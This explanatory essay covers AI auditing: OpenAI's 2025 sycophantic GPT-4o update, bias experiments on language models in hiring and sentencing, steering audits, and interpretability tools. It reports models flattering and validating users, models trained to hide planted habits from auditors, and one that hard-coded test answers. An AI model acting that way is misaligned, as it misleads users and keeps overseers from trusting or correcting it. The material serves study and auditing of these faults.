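On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version praised users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

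The update did well on OpenAI's collections of test questions, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. It also passed the safety tests that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Managers chose to rely on the test results rather than these impressions, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

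OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported otherwise in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because users came back more often. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than the testers' views.

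After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it further by having it write answers, rating each answer with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

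A small example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Let w be the weight on users' approval:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × approval

A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, so its reward is 8 − 3w, where w is the weight on user feedback. A flattering answer scores 6 and 9, so its reward is 6 + 3w. The candid answer has the higher reward as long as w is below one third. At w = 0.3 the rewards are 7.1 for the candid answer and 6.9 for the flattering one, and at w = 0.4 they are 6.8 and 7.2. If two changes each raise w from 0.2 to 0.3 when tested alone, neither makes the model flatter users, but together they raise w to 0.4, which does.

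Anyone who knew about the new reward signal could have predicted the direction of the effect, and some people had predicted it. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported that models trained on simulated user feedback developed harmful behaviour aimed at particular users, and advised against training on such feedback. OpenAI's own staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

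The size of the effect was harder to predict. In the example, the outcome depends on whether w is above or below one third, and nobody can tell from a description of the signals where that threshold lies in a real model. The buttons are also useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Someone who predicted a disaster whenever a developer used such feedback would often have been wrong.

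The most practical use of this knowledge would have been to choose and interpret the tests. Anyone who knew that the update rewarded approval had reason to test for flattery. They also had reason to discount the A/B test, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new signal had trained the model to be liked.

OpenAI's diagnosis is less certain than the one for the health score. The company calls it an "early assessment" and says that the changes "may have" contributed. Obermeyer and colleagues compared models that differed only in the label, but OpenAI has not published a similar comparison for the thumbs-up signal. It withdrew the update within days because of how the model behaved, and did not need the diagnosis to do so.

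The diagnosis mattered more for what OpenAI changed afterwards. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Behaviour and personality problems can now block a release even if the A/B test looks good. The company also planned to take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that solving the problem would take bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

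Withdrawing the update did not end the problem either. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had sycophancy issues. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the first signs to March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received puzzling emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Some users and families have since sued over harm from chatbots. In its account, OpenAI describes what the model wrote but does not estimate how many people acted on it or came to harm.

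### Choosing cases after the harm

Researchers and journalists mostly write about systems that went wrong, and this makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 deployed systems, 10 harm people, and 40 were trained on a questionable label, including 9 of the harmful ones. Someone who studies only the 10 failures will find the questionable label in 90% of them and may conclude that it predicts harm very well. But only 9 of the 40 systems with such a label did harm, so a forecaster who predicted harm from all 40 would have been wrong about 31 of them. The label is still worth knowing about, because only 1 of the other 60 systems did harm.

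No one has counted how many models trained to predict a convenient stand-in for the outcome of interest treat people fairly, or how many chatbot updates used thumbs-up data without causing problems. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it published its account, and withdrew one of them. Each update included many small changes to the training.

Hindsight also makes harms look easier to predict than they were. Once people know that a health score disadvantaged Black patients, it seems obvious that using costs to measure health needs would cause bias, yet an entire industry had missed this. Warnings written before a failure are better evidence, and they exist for Rotterdam's welfare system and ChatGPT. But even these are easier to find after a failure, because few people look for old warnings about a system that worked.

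Which case studies can be written also depends on access. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to share its model. Places that refuse may have worse systems, or they may just be more cautious about legal risk.

Amsterdam is a partial exception. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, recounts that the journalists began talking to the city while it was still preparing the pilot and was confident that its model was fair, so the pilot's failure was not why they chose the case. The city had also put its forecast in writing. Of these cases, Amsterdam is the one where the people who best understood how the system worked were most clearly wrong about what would happen.

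## Experiments on race and gender bias in language models

Experiments avoid choosing cases after harm has occurred, because researchers pick the models first and report whatever they find. Researchers can also change one detail about a job applicant and keep everything else the same. Economists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested language models.

### Names, dialects and salaries

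For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively White or Black name, and the résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks.

The method suits language models even better, because a researcher can show a model the same résumé twice. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5, released in 2023, only the White name got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, so

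gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

That is slightly more than the 1.6 points among human employers in the earlier experiment with 83,000 applications. Of the 13 newer models, the latest from April 2026, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal came from the training that developers use to make models behave well, but they did not compare any model before and after such training.

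Despite these results, language models may still put Black applicants at a disadvantage. An earlier paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with texts in African American English and standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers asked the models about the writer without mentioning race. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions.

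Hofmann and colleagues attribute this contrast to how developers train models. Developers filter web text and use human ratings to remove open racism, but common rating datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat dialects alike. The researchers warn that open prejudice might keep falling while hidden prejudice persists or grows, and that developers would mistake the fall in open prejudice for success.

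Later tests mostly support this. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models it tested rated writers of African American English as less hireable, although the difference was statistically significant in only 14. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the bias both when models compared two texts and when they judged one at a time. So knowing how developers trained the models helped people predict where a bias would remain, without examining activations.

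The result also depends on what the model is asked to do. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini favored women over men for interviews by 1.9 points. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had the same model estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. All five models in their study, most of them fairly old, gave men higher estimates on average.

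Part of that gap comes from wording, since the male versions contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones adjectives such as "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they played a senior expert. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in models from 2024 and earlier, which were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay.

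### A test closer to real hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that the usual tests were too simple. Earlier researchers had found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks repeated the test with about 110 real résumés of IT workers, adding names and pronouns that signalled race and gender. They tried four instructions, from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. Averaged over these instructions, the race gap in interview rates was 2 percentage points or less in each of four open models.

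The researchers then kept the instructions against bias in the prompt and added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose to almost 12 points. Three leading closed models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

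The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, although those passages had looked like an obvious cause. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Having the closed models write a short explanation before each answer removed most of the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the paper's raw results, the average gap rose from about 2 to 8 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 7 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from about 4 to 5 in GPT-4o. An employer could hardly have predicted these numbers from the prompts.

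The explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers searched them for mentions of race or gender, and also had GPT-4o review them, but found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams", calling a military background transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and a recruiter would normally see only one of them.

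Simple tests may miss such a bias partly because the models accept almost every candidate in them. Suppose a model scores candidates, the scores follow a bell curve, and a Black name adds a small fixed bonus. If the model accepts nearly everyone, the bonus changes few decisions, because few candidates are close to the cut-off. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% when the test included Meta's company details. By a rough calculation, a bonus that produces a 12-point gap at 40% would produce a gap of about 6 points at 87%. The gap in the simple test was only 2 points, so the company details probably also changed how the model treated names. Employers should test a model at the acceptance rate they plan to use.

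Karvonen and Marks found all this without looking inside a model. They also tried to predict the gaps, using sparse autoencoders to look for features related to race or gender that influenced a model's decisions while its outputs still seemed fair. Models with more of these features tended to show larger gaps later. But the researchers drew no firm conclusion, because they had only a few models, could have run the analysis in many different ways, and got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

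### Moving the activations to the midpoint

Internal analysis was more useful for repairing the bias. The correction has four steps, which the researchers carried out for race and for gender at every layer of the model:

1. Run the model on short invented descriptions of people, and average the activations for each group. For race, call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each coordinate of the result by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with naturally large values don't dominate, and scale the whole to length 1. This gives a direction u.
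3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each set of activations h with h′ = h − (h·u − b)u.

For example, if the White average lies at 4 along this direction and the Black average at 10, the midpoint is 7. The correction moves every résumé to 7, whether it started at 5 or 9, so the rest of the network can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. Each résumé's position in all other directions stays the same. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

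The table gives the race gap in percentage points, calculated from the paper's raw results and averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates. The last column is the number of points the model lost on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | After correction | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
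| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the correction always brought the bias below 2.5%. This is true of the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out, but with one of the four instructions, the corrected Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

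The correction also reduced bias from a cue that was not used to build it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Mistral favoured the Howard and Morehouse group by 7.6 points before the correction and the Georgetown and Emory group by 1.0 afterwards. An employer who had only deleted the names would have left the original bias in place. Karvonen and Marks did not test the correction on dialect, where the bias is in the opposite direction.

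The correction also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient with both White and Black candidates, which may be a bigger drawback than its effect on the exam score. This matters to an employer who can interview only a few people. When the prompt included details about Meta, the model accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the correction, and 67% of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but removing bias alone should have left both rates between 48% and 59%.

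So a more realistic behavioural test found the problem, an internal method repaired it, and the same test showed that the repair had worked. This fits O'Neil's view that auditors should look for harm and leave repairs to engineers. The repair requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who uses a closed model such as GPT-4o can run the test but not make the repair.

### Steering as an audit

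Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used internal analysis to look for bias rather than repair it. Casper and colleagues had argued for white-box audits but had not given a concrete procedure, and this paper offers one. The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks: convicting and sentencing defendants based on a text they wrote, rating 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks, admitting students to a university, and answering medical exam questions about patients. They used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including some that developers had adapted to law, finance or medicine.

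The auditor first needs a steering direction for race or gender. To find one, Cyberey and colleagues ran each model on texts that carry the concept, such as sentences full of gender stereotypes or pairs of sentences in two dialects. The dialect pairs came from the same two collections as the defendants' texts, but the researchers used different pairs for computing the direction and for testing. They averaged the activations, giving more weight to texts that the model associated strongly with one group, and chose the layer where the concept was easiest to separate. Then they scaled the direction v so that steps from −1 to 1 roughly cover the model's own range, for example from strongly masculine to strongly feminine.

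Next, the auditor removes explicit mentions of gender or race from the test case and changes the activations instead:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far the case already lies along that direction, measured from the average of neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ puts every case at the same neutral point. The auditor then tries 11 values of λ from −1 to 1, records the output y each time, and fits a straight line:

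y = a + Sλ

The slope S is the sensitivity score. If a model convicts 40% of defendants at λ = −1, 50% at 0 and 60% at 1, the slope is 10 percentage points per unit of λ. A model that ignores race should have a slope close to zero.

On admissions and medicine, both the slopes and the ordinary behavioural tests mostly showed little bias. On the other two tasks, the two measures sometimes differed widely. In the behavioural test, Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, convicted writers of African American English only about 2.5 to 3 points more often, but its slope for race was almost 20. On credit, Llama 3.1 rated men as bad risks 0.7 points more often than women when the profile stated the applicant's gender, while its slope was 5.1 in the same direction. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering can reveal a dependence on race or gender that ordinary tests miss.

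These pairs of numbers aren't in the same unit, however. A behavioural test measures the gap between two groups of real texts, while the slope measures the effect of moving a whole step along the scale. If the model responds only to a text's position on this scale, then

gap between groups = S × distance between the groups on the scale

Saul-7B's slope is 19.7, so a gap of 2.9 points would mean that real texts in the two dialects are only about 0.15 steps apart. Both results could then be right, and the smaller one would describe what happens to actual defendants.

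### From steered activations to real people

The conviction results are harder to reconcile in the other models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the conviction rate was for Black than for White defendants in two behavioural tests. It then gives the slopes for two steering directions, one from dialect texts and one from texts in which people wrote about their racial identity.

| Model | Text in dialect | Race stated | Slope, dialect direction | Slope, identity direction |
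|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

In behavioural tests, Saul-7B convicted more people who wrote in African American English, but far fewer people whom the prompt called Black. Cyberey and colleagues take such conflicts as evidence that behavioural tests are unreliable. Hofmann and colleagues' work suggests instead that a model can be lenient towards people it is told are Black and harsh towards people who write in that dialect. The two tests may accurately measure different behaviours, and an auditor would want to know about both.

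Steering Saul-7B gave a slope of 19.7 with one direction and 4.6 with the other, so an auditor who had set a limit of 10 would pass or fail the model depending on which direction they used. The paper attributes the difference to the two directions coming from different layers and having different scales. In each of the other three models, the two slopes were close.

But in those three models, steering towards "Black" raised convictions, while both behavioural tests showed fewer convictions of Black defendants. An official who used the slopes alone to predict whom these models would convict more often would have been wrong for both kinds of real text. Perhaps something else in those texts outweighs the effect that steering isolates.

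Steering did better on credit decisions. Cyberey and colleagues checked its results by removing the stated gender from the 1,000 loan profiles and adding first names, which they ranked from almost always male to almost always female using US birth records. The more feminine the name, the further it lay along the steering direction, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. When the researchers used only names at the two extremes, Llama 3.1 rated men as bad risks more often than women by 4.3 points, up from 0.7 with stated gender. Fin-Llama3, a finance model, had seemed to rate women as bad risks more often when the profiles stated gender, but with names it rated men as bad risks more often, as its slope had indicated. The internal test pointed to a bias that the first behavioural test had missed and the second confirmed.

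This supports the method, but only for gender and credit. The result also depends heavily on the names used. When the researchers included names that are up to 10% mixed, Llama 3.1's gap fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. The effect on a bank's customers therefore depends on their names, and the slope contains no information about those.

A more basic objection is that steering may put a model into a state that no applicant would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose the activations from all real inputs lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a new point r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any real input. Moving activations outside the range of real inputs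 in this way may activate parts of the network that real inputs never use, and the output may still look like what the researcher expected.

Grant and colleagues tested three common techniques, including one that shifts activations along the average difference between two groups, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural range. They don't conclude that the techniques give wrong results, because some shifts don't affect anything the network does afterwards.

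*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which the shift does have an effect. A language model predicted numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on either 300 or 700. Steering it partway from one to the other should have produced a curve of similar width centred on 500, but the curve was much wider. Points on a straight line between two natural states need not be natural, and λ = 0 in a steering audit might be such a point. The average slope can also hide large differences between cases. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a steering vector varies greatly between inputs, and that for some concepts spurious biases contribute much of the effect.

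Cyberey and colleagues checked for side effects. They calculated how much of the variation in credit ratings came from each other fact about an applicant, such as credit history or length of employment. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. So steering left the rest of the credit decision largely intact, which makes the objection less serious for that task. But this check doesn't show that any real applicant's activations would reach the values the researchers set.

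Karvonen and Marks's correction also changes activations artificially, but the objection matters less there. An employer who adopts it uses the altered model on real applicants, so testing its decisions is enough. Nobody will use a steered model to convict or lend, so a steering audit is useful only if it predicts what the ordinary model will do. For now, it makes more sense to treat a steep slope as a reason to write more behavioural tests, as Cyberey and colleagues did with the names, than as an estimate of harm. Cyberey and colleagues compared their scores only with other simulated tests. To find out whether the scores predict harm to real people, researchers would need a bank or employer that uses an open model and will share its decisions.

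## Experiments on whether internal evidence improves judgement

Researchers can test whether internal evidence, such as the result of a steering audit, helps auditors judge a model. They show the evidence to only some of the auditors and compare how often each group gets the right answer. The auditors can be people or AI programs.

Experts have expected very different results. Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find most of a model's faults, such as a tendency to lie. Anthropic, the AI company he runs, aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A month later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argued that more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability research had produced almost nothing useful and that the field deserved fewer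 resources. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge the field by the decisions it makes possible. They ask researchers to compare its methods with ordinary ones, such as rewording a prompt, and to test explanations on the people who would use them. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

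Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about size. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can use has to fit into about a paragraph. Anything that short leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to Google DeepMind, which cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The argument about size counts against hoping for a complete explanation, but an auditor may not need one. A short hint such as "this model reacts to women's names" is enough to suggest a test. Hendrycks and Hiscott also do not reject internal evidence altogether. They favour working with patterns across many neurons, much as the steering audits for bias do.

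### Searching for planted behaviours

Amodei admitted that there was still "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". To narrow it, one team at Anthropic had planted a fault in a model and other teams had looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But people can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh as often as the researchers like.

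The researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 odd or worrying habits. One habit was to flatter every user, another to favour Russia's interests subtly in policy discussions, and another to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They made four versions for each habit by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a version and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the habit, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for every combination of version and tool.

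With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were behavioural. They make the model continue a piece of plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the agent has started. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it in these less familiar situations. The tools didn't help when the agent had to come up with the inputs itself, but when a second AI model supplied a varied batch, the success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

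The five internal tools did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their habit from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on versions that had learned from examples and had the same milder training. With the stronger training against confessing, the agent did between 3 and 4 points worse with internal tools than without them. The worst tool steered models towards honesty and cut overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

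Sometimes an internal tool made a large difference. One version expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features for regulation and criticism of government kept appearing and prompted it to ask about AI policy. However, with two of the behavioural tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs.

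The agent also failed to use good hints. One version cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the truth, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool finds the right evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. A better agent might close some of this gap, since this one was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model available.

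An earlier experiment had produced better results for internal tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep one of three kinds of secret: a particular word, an instruction written in code, or the user's gender. A small auditing model had to guess the secret from one exchange with the trained model and the output of a tool. Internal tools improved its guesses in most settings. The same tools gave almost no help when applied to the model before its secret training, so they were picking up the secret itself. But behavioural methods did better here too. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, either starting the model's answer for it or making it write as the user exposed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though hardly anything exposed the secret word.

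The auditor in this experiment had an easier job than the agent in AuditBench. It knew what kind of secret to look for, and the researchers gave it the tool's output. A few telling words from the activations are enough to answer whether a model takes its user to be a man or a woman. The AuditBench agent had to decide when to use its tool and find the right hypothesis among many possible ones. An auditor who already suspects a particular bias has a task more like the one in this experiment.

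Cywiński and colleagues also found a flaw in their first draft. They had trained two of the three kinds of model almost entirely on material connected with the secret, which biased the activations towards it. With the secret word, this made internal tools look "unrealistically effective". For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Anyone who plants a behaviour to test a tool can make the same mistake.

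### Planted flaws in medical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a planted-flaw test on a task with more obvious social stakes. Using records from a large stroke trial, they trained models to predict which patients would die or lose their independence within six months. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a certain symptom. Others treated a known danger sign as protective, or made the risk jump at an arbitrary age or blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than the AuditBench agent, audited the copies. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

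For two unaltered neural networks, Liu and Yang also let it read the weights. They asked it each time to write a simple formula that imitated the network. The formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. These networks were tiny and had only 25 inputs, so queries could cover most of what they did. The result doesn't carry over to a chatbot, which accepts any text, but many models that score patients or benefit claimants are about this simple.

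GPT-6 Astra raised false alarms despite having good access to outputs. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. A simple script found all 24 planted flaws, although the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

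An accurate description of a model may also fail to describe patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 surprising relationships that the unaltered models had learned, but only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. Likewise, an accurate description of the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have shown what patients cost, not how ill they were.

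### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Nobody planted the hiring bias that Karvonen and Marks found, and the same is true of most harmful behaviour in deployed systems. Both also worked on CHIVE, an experiment on behaviour that had arisen by itself, described in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an open model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and drew 30 answers to each. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked out surprising answers and looked for their causes with counterfactual tests, editing the prompt and drawing 30 new answers after each edit.

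In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator changed only the names of the two inputs, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers, which indicates that the original names had caused it.

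Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether internal evidence helps to predict such results. A predicting model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points counted as effective, and edits that had moved it by 15 points or less counted as ineffective. The researchers left out everything in between. In some runs the predictor could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

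- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes in words what the activations at a chosen point represent.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the strongest features at that point, with a label for each.

The table shows how often the predictor rated an effective edit as more likely to matter than an ineffective one, for pairs picked at random. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

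| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers allowed more questions per case, tried other settings, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night revising the prompts for each tool, but none of this helped. The tools didn't help with a second open model, Qwen3-8B, either.

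The likely reason is that the tools reported topics rather than causes. Their output usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other. The researchers searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement of the cause, and found one for 3 of 479 effective edits (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones. But the predictor could mostly get the same information from the conversation, and adding the hints to its estimate raised the score by only 0.001.

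When a description changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit wouldn't matter. This made Claude Opus 4.8 more accurate on edits that had no effect (81% instead of 74%) and less accurate on edits that had one (63% instead of 73%). In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma thinking of a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly traced the name to the default setting.

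The predictors could read activations but not change them. This ruled out steering, and also activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Karvonen and colleagues set this rule because a predictor that can intervene is more or less running the experiment whose result it should predict. That makes sense for a fair comparison, but CHIVE therefore does not test the methods that had worked best on hiring bias. Anyone who can query the model could also run the edit directly instead of predicting its result. The experiment is therefore a stand-in for harder questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model had privately recognised that it was being tested.

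The cut-offs also matter for questions about discrimination. A race gap of 12 points in interview rates can arise because the name determines the outcome for a few résumés, or because it slightly changes the chances for many. CHIVE covers only the first kind of effect. It would have counted an edit that changed a candidate's chances by 12 points as ineffective, although over thousands of applications many people would lose an interview because of such a difference.

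Karvonen and colleagues tested a claim sometimes made by defenders of interpretability, that its tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. They used four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data but left the answers in the original language. Two older Claude models, whose training data could not have included these cases, received only a description of each behaviour. They named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But four cases are very few, and the descriptions were written by people who already knew the answer. The AuditBench run with the sparse autoencoder is a partial counterexample, because the tool suggested something that chatting with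 the model had almost never revealed.

### Audit reports with the wrong evidence

Auditors also have to write reports and support their claims. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how internal evidence affects this task. The auditor was a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the cases were 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. For each passage, the auditor had to identify who must do what and cite evidence from a package. It did this with ten kinds of package, producing 600 reports in total. Some packages contained notes on the text, such as key sentences. Others contained internal evidence about how an even smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, including labels from a sparse autoencoder. One kind contained internal evidence from a different case, which the auditor was not told.

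Reviewers scored the reports for four kinds of package on a scale from 1 to 5. "Grounding" is how closely a report ties its claims to the passage. "Misuse" is how much a report relies on irrelevant internal evidence or reads too much into it, so a low score is better.

| Package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
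| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
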